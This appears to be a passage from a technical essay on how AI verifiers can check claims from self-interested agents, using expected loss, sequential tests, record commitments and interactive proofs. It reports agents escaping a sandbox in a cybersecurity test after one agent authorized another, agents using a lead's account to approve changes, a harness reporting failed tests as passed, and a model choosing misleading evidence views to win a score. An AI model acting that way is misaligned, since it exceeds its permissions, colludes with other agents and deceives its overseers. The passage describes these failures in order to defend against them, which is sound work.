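The formula explains much of this loss. An agent that expects to succeed 70% of the time would act on a first piece of advice it disagreed with only if it rated the recommended action above 0.89. Two of the three kinds of task involved a single decision, so an honest advisor had no chance to build trust. Verifiers face the same trade-off. A verifier that distrusts every statement will reject true claims it could have accepted, which is the error that MixTalk's measure of paranoia counts. It can make fewer of these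 errors by learning from checked cases which sources deserve more trust.

A more selective approach is to tell the verifier what the source stands to gain. In one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, models read short scenarios about finance, property or medicine in which one person recommended something to another. The scenarios varied the relationship between the two people and how much the recommender earned for the recommendation. The four large models without step-by-step reasoning weighed these motives much as the formula predicts, with correlations from 0.79 to 0.91. Reasoning models matched the formula less closely, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.72.

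The correlations fell below 0.2 when three of the models read 300 real advertisements from YouTube videos. Adding a sentence that asked them to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, but the highest was only 0.31. The models did better on short advertisements than on long ones. These correlations measure how well a model's rating of a product fits its own ratings of the seller's motives, so they don't show whether the product is good, and the models are from 2024. Still, a developer could try stating the incentive explicitly, with a sentence such as "this agent earns a reward for every accepted fix", and keeping the source's own account short.

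### Approvals that other agents pass on

A source can also claim that an action is permitted. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Robinson and colleagues report that one agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on their shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and ran the code.

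*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, generally favors good judgment over strict rules. It makes exceptions where errors would be severe, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. All three can apply to an approval that another agent passes on, so a firm rule makes sense. If the coding agent writes that the technical lead has approved its change, the verifier should treat this as a claim that an approval exists and confirm it with the lead or in a record that the agent can't write to.

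If the agent can write to the record, an official approval in it may be only the agent's word. At Manji's startup, for example, agents submitted approvals through the technical lead's account.

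## When to ask for more evidence, and which evidence to ask for

Each request for more evidence takes time and computing, so a verifier should ask only if the answer is likely enough to improve its decision. The expected value of information is how much, on average, a piece of evidence would lower the loss from the final decision, not counting the time and computing needed to get it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

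Take the losses from earlier: 20 for accepting a broken fix, 4 for rejecting a working one and 1 for abstaining. Suppose the coding agent's fix is 80% likely to work. Accepting has an expected loss of 4 and rejecting 3.2, so the verifier should abstain, with a loss of 1. But it could first run a test that 99% of working fixes pass and only 5% of broken ones do:

| Result | Chance of this result | Probability that the fix works | Best response | Expected loss |
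|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.802 | 0.988 | Accept | 0.25 |
| Fail | 0.198 | 0.040 | Reject | 0.16 |

The test lowers the expected loss from 1 to 0.23, so the verifier should run it if doing so adds a loss of less than about 0.77.

Now suppose that 90% of working fixes and 60% of broken ones pass the only available test. A pass would raise the probability that the fix works from 0.80 to 0.86, and a failure would lower it to 0.50. The test is informative, but it has no value for this decision because the verifier would abstain after either result, as it would have without the test.

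Several weak tests can still be worth something together, which a verifier would miss if it valued each test separately. Four independent tests of this kind have a combined value of about 0.06, because four passes would justify accepting the fix and three or four failures would justify rejecting it.

The verifier's uncertainty is an unreliable guide to whether it should ask for more evidence. In the coding example, it would accept at a probability of 0.97, with an expected loss of 0.60. The stronger test would lower that loss to 0.07, so it is worth 0.53 even though the verifier is already confident. Some systems ask only when confidence falls in a middle band. The fact-checker in Vinod's *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) splits a claim into small facts and searches the web only for those with a support score between 0.25 and 0.80. Without the searches, its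 F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 66.7% to 62.0% on one set of biomedical claims. But in the coding example, a band from 0.25 to 0.95 would make the verifier run the worthless test at 0.80 and skip the valuable one at 0.97.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) compared the two approaches for agents that can ask users questions. The value-of-information rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, and it needed no tuning for each task.

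### Asking repeatedly

A verifier may need several results before it can decide whether a fix works. It can use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s for quality control in manufacturing. The verifier keeps a score that starts at 1. After each result, it multiplies the score by the probability of that result if the fix works, divided by its probability if the fix is broken. It accepts the fix when the score reaches an upper boundary, rejects it when the score falls to a lower one, and otherwise asks for another result.

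Let α be the tolerable chance of accepting a broken fix and β the tolerable chance of rejecting a working one. The boundaries are then approximately (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), or 19 and 1/19 if both chances are 5%. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that each test passes 90% of the time for a working fix and 50% of the time for a broken one. A pass multiplies the score by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.2. The verifier therefore accepts after six straight passes and rejects after two straight failures. After one early failure, it needs eight passes to accept instead of six. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no procedure with the same error rates needs fewer results on average.

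These boundaries limit how often the verifier accepts broken fixes and rejects working ones, whatever share of fixes is broken. A verifier with a starting probability that the fix works can use the cost thresholds instead. If that probability is 80%, the odds that the fix works are 4 to 1. The acceptance threshold of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so the score needs to reach only 19/4 = 4.75, which takes three passes.

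The verifier should not keep collecting results and repeating an ordinary significance test until the fix passes. Such a test sets the number of results in advance and computes a p-value, here the chance that a broken fix would do at least this well. Accepting only when the p-value is below 5% then limits the chance of accepting a broken fix to 5%. But if the verifier recalculates the p-value after every result and accepts as soon as it falls below 5%, a broken fix that has a 50% chance of passing each test will be accepted within 20 tests 9.9% of the time. Each recalculation gives the broken fix another chance to be accepted by luck. If the verifier keeps testing indefinitely, it is certain to accept eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

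An e-process avoids this problem. It is a running score that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the claim is false, under any rule for when to stop. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains such a score as the money of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis, here "the fix is broken", in a game that offers no expected profit if the hypothesis is true.

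Wald's score is an e-process. For a broken fix, the score is multiplied by 1.8 half the time and by 0.2 the other half, so the average multiplier is 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a broken fix's score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the verifier accepts only at a score of 20, it will accept at most 5% of broken fixes, however often it looks at the score and whenever it stops. It can also abstain at any point without raising that rate. The scoring rule in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works the same way, except that one failed check takes the score to zero.

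A verifier that updates a probability with Bayes' rule can also stop asking for evidence at any point, because the updated probability depends only on the starting probability and the evidence (*Knowing When to Stop*, 2026). But the starting probability may be a guess, and if it is wrong, the updated probability can be wrong too. The e-process needs no starting probability, and its 5% limit holds even if working fixes pass less than 90% of the time, though acceptance then takes longer.

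The limit holds only if a broken fix has at most a 50% chance of passing each new test, given the results so far. This may not be true when tests overlap. A broken fix that has passed two tests of the same function will probably pass a third, so the verifier should give that third pass less weight or test something else.

Sometimes the source decides when to stop, for example by sending results one at a time until it declares the work finished. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, study contracts in which an agent pays an entry fee, produces data and stops when it chooses. They prove that, when payment comes at the end, agents with false claims can't expect a profit if and only if the payment divided by the fee is an e-process. Suppose submitting a fix costs the agent 1, and reaching a score of 20 earns it 20. A broken fix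 reaches 20 at most 5% of the time, so its expected payment is at most 1 under any stopping rule. This protection requires every result to enter the score, because the score can only rise if the agent leaves out failures.

### E-valuator and the error it controls

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, apply these ideas to agents that work in steps. Another model scores the run after each step, and E-valuator decides when the scores are bad enough to stop it. The method works as follows:

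1. The developer collects a few hundred past runs, with the score after every step and a label for whether the final output was correct.
2. Using part of these data, E-valuator trains a simple classifier for each step to predict from the scores so far whether the final output will be correct. It converts the prediction into a ratio: how likely these scores are in a failing run, divided by how likely they are in a successful one.
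3. Using the rest of the data, it finds the highest ratio that each successful run ever reached. It sets a threshold that, with high probability, at most a chosen share of successful runs will cross.
4. On a new run, it updates the ratio after every step and flags the run as soon as the ratio crosses the threshold. If the run ends without a flag, E-valuator accepts it.

The third step is necessary because the classifier only estimates the ratios. If they were exact, Ville's inequality would give the threshold directly. This step also requires a minimum amount of data, which is 116 successful runs for a 5% limit with Sadhuka and colleagues' settings.

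E-valuator limits the false alarm rate, the share of successful runs that it flags as failures. A low limit does not stop the system from accepting bad work, since a system that never flagged anything would have a false alarm rate of zero. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a developer can swap the two hypotheses to limit missed failures instead. That version is more useful for the coding verifier because accepting a broken fix is five times as bad as rejecting a working one.

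On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Sadhuka and colleagues set E-valuator's false alarm limit at 40%. It flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Applying a cutoff of 0.4 to the scoring model's own probabilities flagged 84% of failing runs but also 60% of successful ones. On a set of math problems, stopping flagged runs early preserved 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. The scoring models were old, and a better one should catch more failures at the same limit. As with other calibrated thresholds, the guarantee depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs, and an adaptive source can make them differ.

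*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) addresses the related problem of choosing among verifiers with different prices while limiting both false acceptance and false rejection.

### Whether models ask when it is worthwhile

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether models choose the right checks. Their benchmark has 324 scenarios in which a model makes three decisions about an imperfect partner, such as whether to rely on its work, test it, help it or take over. Each prompt includes the partner's success rate, the feedback each action gives and all the costs. Chu and Huang could therefore calculate the best action at every point by working through every possible continuation.

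In 74 of the scenarios, the model worked with two partners, one of which it might later replace, and it could first pay to test either of them. Testing was the best choice in 42 scenarios and a waste in the other 32:

| Model | Unneeded tests (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) | Other errors when a test was useful (of 42) | All three decisions right (of all 324 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
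| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 0 | 4 | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 2 | 4 | 77.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13 | 4 | 2 | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 2 | 2 | 62.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 8 | 4 | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14 | 5 | 4 | 56.5% |

Together, the seven models bought 108 unneeded tests in 224 opportunities. Of these, 61 would have had no value even if they were free, because no result could have improved a later decision. The rest could have helped, but not enough to justify the price. In one scenario, every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought a test that cost 0.30 and reduced later losses by only 0.046 on average. In all but one of the 108 cases, the model tested the partner it was going to keep.

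The models skipped a useful test less often, in 21 of 294 opportunities. In another 20 cases, they made a different mistake, such as testing the wrong partner. GPT-5.6 Sol made no errors in these 74 opening decisions and chose the best action at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios.

The other models did respond to evidence, but often chose the wrong action. Chu and Huang also gave the models 36 pairs of histories and checked whether the models changed their decision when they should. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its decision in all 36 pairs, but it chose the best action for both histories in only 31. In one pair, the best choice was an ordinary contract after a success and a stricter one after a failure. Sonnet chose the stricter contract after the success and an even more expensive one after the failure.

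Some models also missed information they could have obtained through ordinary work. In 15 scenarios, the best first action had a slightly higher immediate cost but revealed information that was useful later. For example, a planner could reserve the routes suggested by two advisers, which would show only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser raised the immediate cost from 1.837 to 1.860 but showed whether that adviser was right, which lowered the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Claude Sonnet 5 made the better long-term choice in only one of the 15 scenarios. When seven of these scenarios instead offered the information as a paid audit, it bought the audit every time. A verifier could make the same mistake by running all the tests as a single pass-or-fail job, which saves effort but does not show which part of the fix is broken.

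Better probabilities alone may not solve the problem. When Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities for the partner's hidden state in 24 scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four decisions but got three others wrong that it had previously got right. They ran each scenario only once per model. A developer could also have a program calculate the expected loss of each action from the verifier's estimates, but those estimates might be poor because a real verifier's prompt does not state how often each result occurs.

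### What to ask for

A good request names the missing item, could change the verdict and is hard to satisfy if the claim is false. Suppose again that the fix is 80% likely to work and that the agent has seven more test results, each with the usual 90% and 50% pass rates. If the agent answers truthfully but chooses which results to show, three possible requests have very different values:

| Request | Chance that the agent can satisfy it if the fix works | Chance if it is broken | Value |
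|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure the fix works?" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| "Show three more passing tests." | over 99.9% | 77% | 0.04 |
| "Run the test that reproduces the reported fault." | 99% | 5% | 0.77 |

Vague questions often get vague answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) notes that models tend to ask generic, safe questions that reveal little. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built a benchmark of 43 planning tasks to measure how well agents avoid such questions. An operator knows facts that are missing from the agent's records, such as that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, but answers only questions about a specific object. Asking whether there are more constraints therefore reveals nothing, and the agent has to ask about vehicle 1's return time to learn the deadline.

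Some of the hidden facts change the best plan. Others sound just as important but leave it unchanged, such as a similar deadline for another vehicle that would be back in time anyway. Of the four models tested, GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. Before submitting a first plan, the other three uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the similar facts that didn't, so they barely favored the useful ones. Even when GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions on one group of larger tasks, it learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

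A fact can affect the outcome without being worth asking about. In one of the tasks, a change in the price of glucose syrup lowered a candy maker's best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but didn't change the best recipe. Before asking a question, the verifier should consider what it would do after each possible answer, and drop the question if its response would always be the same.

Bronder (2026) turned this test into a program in *Why Didn't It Check?*. A model had to pick the one candidate in a small table that met certain rules, but one entry was missing and the model could look it up. The program tried every possible value for the missing entry and classed the entry as necessary if different values led to different correct answers. It could do this without knowing the true answer. Qwen3-32B gave a definite answer without looking up a necessary entry in 33 of 512 responses, while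 Gemma 4 always looked it up. In a separate experiment with 64 cases, the program forced a lookup whenever Qwen had answered without looking up a necessary entry. This added 21 lookups, corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 that had been right by luck.

The same method works for the coding agent's seven missing results. If the project requires all ten tests to pass, any one of the seven could turn an acceptance into a rejection, so the verifier needs them all. Once one valid test has failed, the verifier can reject the fix without the other results, though they may help the agent repair it.

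To find requests that a false claim would fail, the verifier has to look for evidence against the claim, but models tend to look for evidence in its favor. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues had models guess a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing examples and learning whether each one fit. If the rule is "any increasing numbers" and the model guesses "even numbers in increasing order", testing 3, 5, 9 can reveal the mistake, but testing 8, 10, 12 can't because it fits both rules. Most models mainly proposed examples that fit their current guess. Prompts that told them to try opposites, or to keep track of both the rule and its complement, raised average success from 42% to 56% among models that reasoned before answering. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) also found that agents chose experiments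 that could separate competing explanations barely more often than chance.

The verifier could ask the coding agent for a test that uses the input that triggered the original fault, and should check that the test fails on the old code. A test that passes on both versions does not show that the change fixed anything. The verifier should also run the test itself where possible. One of the judge prompts that Brown and colleagues used requires the judge to rerun the relevant tests, reproduce the original fault and treat a statement such as "8 tests passing" as unverified. Only a few kinds of evidence, such as a log on the agent's own machine, have to come from the source.

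### When to stop asking

The verifier should stop when no remaining request, or set of requests, is worth its price. It may need to continue even after the probability passes the acceptance threshold. In the opening example, a pass on the strong test raises the probability to 0.988. Another independent test of the same quality would still be worth 0.22, so the verifier should run it if it costs 0.10. After a second pass, the expected loss is 0.013. No further test could save more than that, so the verifier should accept. If the second test cost 0.30 instead, the verifier should accept after the first pass.

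Evidence can never be worth more than the expected loss of the best response available now, and applying this limit requires no knowledge of the tests. If abstaining carries a loss of 1, no request that adds more than 1 to the loss is worthwhile. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) points out that repeating a check that has already settled the question is worth nothing. Overspending can outweigh the benefit of good judgment, as it did for GPT-4.1-mini in MixTalk.

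Choosing the best request also takes computation, especially if the value of one item depends on another. In *ActiveEvidence*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a controller that decides which images an agent should inspect. It keeps upper and lower limits on the value of each option and stops calculating once no other option could be better than its choice by more than a set tolerance. On average, it evaluated 19.6 interactions between pieces of evidence per decision instead of 191.4. When the controller certified a choice, the full calculation led to the same action 99.2% of the time. The certificate covers only the controller's own estimates of value, which could be wrong.

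If the verifier stops asking while the probability is still between the two thresholds, it should abstain and tell the reviewer what it asked for, what it received and which result would have settled the case.

Passing many weak tests does not justify accepting a broad claim. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the conclusion that a system has no serious weakness from the conclusion that a particular auditor's search will not find one. The two become equivalent only in the long run, and only if the search is good enough to find any weakness that exists. A verifier that has run out of useful tests may therefore have to accept a narrower claim, such as "the reported fault no longer occurs", and abstain on the rest.

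### What a refused or evaded request shows

As with silence, what a refusal shows depends on how often an honest source would be unable to answer. Suppose the verifier asks the agent for the strong test's result, and the agent will report a pass but withhold a failure. Starting from 80%, the probability that the fix works after a refusal is:

- 0.20 if the agent is unable to run the test 5% of the time, so the verifier should reject
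- 0.31 if it is unable 10% of the time, so the verifier should abstain
- 0.67 if it is unable half the time, so the verifier should also abstain.

If the agent gives a reason for refusing to provide evidence, the verifier should check it. A missing license or a server outage leaves traces that the agent doesn't control, and confirming the reason makes the refusal much less suspicious.

An evasive reply answers a different question, for example by showing passes on other tests. The verifier should record that the item is still missing, ask for it once more by name, and treat a second evasive reply as a refusal. But an incomplete answer doesn't prove bad faith. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator, and none had a reason to hide anything. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct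 it.

When evidence is missing, a model can wrongly keep an unsupported answer or wrongly treat the gap as a sign of failure. Bronder replayed 33 cases in which Qwen had answered too soon, this time giving it a reply that contained no information. Qwen kept its unsupported answer every time, although it withdrew all 33 when the reply contained evidence against them. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a judge saw only a customer-service agent's goal and final answer. The prompt said that not seeing the steps was not evidence of failure, but the judge still flagged 33% of the good runs. A developer should therefore not rely on the prompt alone to handle missing evidence. A program can record whether the requested item arrived and block acceptance while a required item is missing. The developer can also decide in advance how the verifier should respond when a source refuses a request, based on how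 often honest sources fail to answer.

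## Keeping the source from choosing what is checked

A source can't hide its failures by choosing what to show if the verifier picks the items to check after the source has committed to a full record it can no longer change. This is called commit-then-sample. Suppose the coding agent claims that its fix handles 40 customer files correctly. It has a record of each run, and four of the 40 records contradict the claim, but the verifier has time to check only 10. If the agent chooses the 10, it can leave out those four. If the verifier draws 10 at random but the agent can still edit the records before handing them over, the agent can rewrite any bad ones that were drawn. So the agent has to commit to all 40 records before the draw.

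The first record drawn is good with probability 36/40, the second with probability 35/39, and so on. Multiplying the first ten fractions gives a 0.30 chance of missing all four contradictions, so the verifier finds at least one with probability 0.70.

| Records drawn | Chance of finding a contradiction if 4 of 40 contradict the claim | Chance if only 1 of 40 does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
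| 10 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.998 | 0.75 |

Suppose that a working fix leaves no contradictory records, a broken one leaves four, and the two are equally likely at the start. Finding ten clean records then raises the probability that the fix works to 0.77, and finding 20 raises it to about 0.95, the acceptance threshold in the coding example. The number of draws needed grows much more slowly than the total number of records. Even in a very large set, 29 draws would find a contradiction with probability 0.95 if 10% of the records contradicted the claim.

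Random sampling is a poor way to find a single decisive failure. If one record in 40 is bad, the verifier would have to check 38 to have a 95% chance of finding it. If it knows which records are likely to be bad, it should check those as well as the random ones.

The verifier also has to stop the source from avoiding the records drawn. If it replaced every record that the agent couldn't produce, the agent could claim to have lost the four bad ones, so a missing record should normally count as a contradiction. A failed draw has to count too, because an agent that could resubmit the same 40 records for a fresh draw of 10 would have a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

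### Fixing the record and drawing from it

A source can commit to a record without sending all of it. It computes a hash, a short string that changes if anything in the record changes, and sends the hash to the verifier. The source can also use a Merkle tree, which lets the verifier check single items. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes this method and newer alternatives. The source hashes each item, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, is left. It sends the root to the verifier. When the verifier asks for item 17, the source sends that item and the neighboring hashes on the path to the root, at most six for 40 items. The verifier uses these to recompute the root and compares the result with the root it already has.

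The source should commit to its record as it works, because otherwise it could produce several complete records and commit to the best one. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a system that commits at regular checkpoints. Each checkpoint contains the number of entries so far and a hash of all of them, so nobody can later shorten or alter that part of the record unnoticed. Entries written since the last checkpoint are not yet protected.

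The draw must be unpredictable. Someone who knows which voting precincts an audit will skip can alter the count there, and even knowing that the selection is biased in some way helps them. The Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* describes how several people, including members of the public, roll ten-sided dice to produce a random number. A public program then uses that number and the list of ballots to select the sample, so observers can reproduce it. A developer should likewise leave the draw to a program that gets its random number after the commitment. A language model's own "random" choices might follow a pattern that an adaptive source could learn.

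### A sealed record can be false from the start

Commitment prevents later changes to a record, but the record may have been false when the source wrote it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on agent harnesses, the programs that carry out an agent's tool calls and record what happened. They gave one harness a chain of hashes over its own record and made it record events falsely. In 14 runs it left out a model reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

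Records can also be incomplete without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason, and nothing in those records showed that calls were missing.

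Careful reading is not enough to find such problems. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered ones, but also 42% of the originals.

Their remedy is a second record that the harness can't write to. A separate program logs every message between the harness and the model, and every process and file change on the machine. A simple comparison then finds items that are in only one of the two records. Dai and colleagues settled the comparison rules before collecting 84 new runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms. It also exposed a harness that reported failed tests as passed, both to the model and in its own record. The message log contained the same false report, but the process log showed that the tests had exited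 with an error.

This method has gaps. For the last test run of a session, the second record shows only whether it succeeded or failed, because the harness never sends the printed output back to the model. Whoever operates the machine could also rewrite both records, unless another party, such as the model's provider, keeps its own copy.

None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. A verifier that draws 10 of 40 records should therefore repeat those 10 runs where it can, as well as reading the records, so that a false record fails the check even if the agent committed to it honestly.

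### When the verifier can check only one thing

A verifier that can make very few checks can sometimes do better by letting the source choose what is checked and holding it to a higher standard in return. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request. Whether the request is justified depends on two facts. The speaker knows both and will say whatever helps, while the listener can check only one.

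In one of their examples, a worker claims to have done well on average in two previous jobs, and the employer has time to call only one former boss. Suppose the score for each job is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the employer wants to hire the worker if the two scores add up to at least 1. If the employer always calls the first boss and hires on a score of 0.5 or more, a quarter of the decisions are wrong. Asking the worker for both scores and then checking one at random is no better, because an unqualified worker can tell the truth about one job, exaggerate the other and go undetected half the time.

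The best rule is to let the worker choose which boss to call and to hire only if that boss gives a score of at least 2/3. This rule gets one decision in six wrong, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can do better. The minimum score is above 0.5 because the worker will pick the job with the higher score. If false acceptance is five times as bad as false rejection, as in the coding example, the best minimum for a rule of this kind rises to 0.86.

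Choosing what to check at random works better when one fact reveals nothing by itself. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can question only one of them. The judge can ask the lawyer what each witness said, then check one at random. If each witness is equally likely to have given any of ten accounts, the judge decides wrongly in 5% of cases, compared with 9% under the best rule without a random choice.

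The two methods can also be combined. If a claim is true when at least two of three facts are favorable, the speaker should name two and the listener should check one of them at random. If each fact is equally likely to be favorable or not, this rule is wrong in 3/16 of cases, compared with 1/4 for the best rule without a random choice.

An AI verifier can therefore let the source nominate evidence, but it must decide beforehand what that evidence has to show. The results also assume that a check reveals the truth. If the source can fabricate the item it nominates, the higher standard gives no protection.

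### Choosing how the evidence is measured

Even if nobody can change or omit any data, a source can influence the verdict by choosing how to summarize them. Oikonomou and Raonic (2026), in *The Verifier Is Part of the Simulator*, call this evidence-view gaming. They studied a verifier that checks physical equations against simulated data but sees only a numerical summary of the data. It has a library of candidate terms and can identify the equation, conclude that the library lacks a necessary term, or give no verdict. The 12 permitted summaries, or views, differed in how many moments in time they sampled (7, 13 or 25) and how many mathematical test functions they applied (2 to 5).

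A scoring rule awarded 10 points for any definite verdict, plus a margin bonus of up to 1 point for identifying an equation or up to 4 for rejecting the library. In one case, the view with 25 samples and two test functions led to the right equation and scored 10.87. The view with seven samples and five test functions led to a wrong verdict but scored 13.77. It was too coarse to follow the motion, so the verifier mistook the numerical error for missing physics and rejected the library.

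Oikonomou and Raonic compared three ways of choosing the view. The first picks the view with the highest score. The second gives a verdict only if four prescribed views, with the same number of samples but different numbers of test functions, all give the same definite result. The third always uses the view with 25 samples and five test functions.

| Benchmark | How the view is chosen | Correct | Wrong | No verdict | Coverage |
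|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark (1,800 cases) | Highest score | 300 | 1,500 | 0 | 100% |
| | Agreement of four views | 1,435 | 3 | 362 | 79.89% |
| | Fixed fine view | 1,442 | 41 | 317 | 82.39% |
| PDEBench (900 cases) | Highest score | 828 | 72 | 0 | 100% |
| | Agreement of four views | 645 | 0 | 255 | 71.67% |
| | Fixed fine view | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Choosing by score made the verifier reject the library in all 1,800 cases of the main benchmark. This was correct in only the 300 cases where a term was missing. A better scoring rule would have helped, but even the best adjustment Oikonomou and Raonic found in hindsight left 13 errors in 180 cases.

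Requiring the four views to agree removed nearly all the errors but led to more abstentions. Compared with the fixed fine view, it avoided 38 errors and added 45 abstentions on the main benchmark, so it is better there if an error is more than about 1.2 times as bad as an abstention. On PDEBench, a separate set of simulations, it was worse at any ratio because the fixed fine view was right every time. Agreement also doesn't prove that an answer is right, since the four views share information, and all three remaining errors came from groups that used only seven samples.

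Language models made similar choices when their instructions rewarded such choices. When asked to be accurate, Claude Opus 4.8 chose a view that led to a wrong verdict in 2 of the 180 cases where the library was complete. It chose such a view in 174 of those cases when asked to maximize the score, and in 179 when asked to report missing physics. In a separate conversation, it named the view with seven samples and five test functions as the least trustworthy in 188 of 216 cases. It still chose that view in 175 of those 188 cases when asked to report missing physics.

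A coding agent has similar freedom when it chooses the time limit, the rounding tolerance or the random seed for a test. The developer should fix these settings before anyone knows which verdict they lead to, and use the finest setting that the budget allows. Requiring the same verdict under several settings also helps when nobody knows which setting is reliable. Oikonomou and Raonic did not test this requirement against an agent that can construct its own views.

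### Questioning in rounds

The verifier can also question the source, choosing each question after hearing the previous answer. Computer scientists study this as an interactive proof, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. A good procedure is complete, meaning that an honest prover with a true claim will probably convince the verifier, and sound, meaning that the verifier will probably reject a false claim whatever the prover says.

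More rounds of checking can quickly improve soundness. If a false claim passes each check with probability at most one half, it passes five in a row at most about 3.1% of the time. But the one-half limit has to hold in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Repeating "are you sure?" doesn't help, because a false claim can pass every time. Questions that follow the source's own answers are also risky, because the source can steer them toward things it can defend.

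*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a way to ask such questions and keep the guarantee. The verifier writes a complete list of requirements before the conversation starts. In each round, it draws a random check from the list with a fixed probability, and otherwise asks whatever seems most useful. Suppose it draws from the list half the time, and a random check catches a false claim with probability one half. A false claim then has at most a 0.75 chance of passing each round, even if the other questions catch nothing. The verifier needs 11 passed rounds to bring the chance of false acceptance below 5%, compared with five if every round used a random check.

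Each round also gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose an honest source answers adequately 99% of the time, and the verifier checks correctly 99% of the time. By the paper's formula, a true claim then passes five rounds with probability at least 0.90, but the lower bound for 29 rounds is only 0.56. The best procedure therefore uses a few checks that a false claim is unlikely to pass, because a long series of weak checks can reject many true claims.

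### Prover-Verifier Deliberation

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tried questioning in rounds with ordinary language models and no further training. Their procedure, Prover-Verifier Deliberation, decides which answers to multiple-choice questions are reliable enough to report:

1. The prover chooses an answer and supports it with a short argument and three to five claims that the verifier can check separately.
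2. The verifier accepts if all the claims are specific, checkable and consistent, and rejects if it finds a clear error. Otherwise, it challenges the claim it finds most suspicious.
3. The prover defends that claim and may change its answer. The verifier then decides again, up to a limit of 12 turns, after which the attempt counts as rejected.
4. The system treats the answer as reliable only if the verifier accepted it and the prover never changed it.

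The verifier sees the prover's answers but not its hidden reasoning. Sedoc and colleagues tested several pairs of models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set that covers many fields. In this table, coverage is the share of answers that the system treats as reliable:

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Coverage | Accuracy of reliable answers | Accuracy of the rest |
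|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| | Same, with at least one challenge required | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
| | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
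| | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

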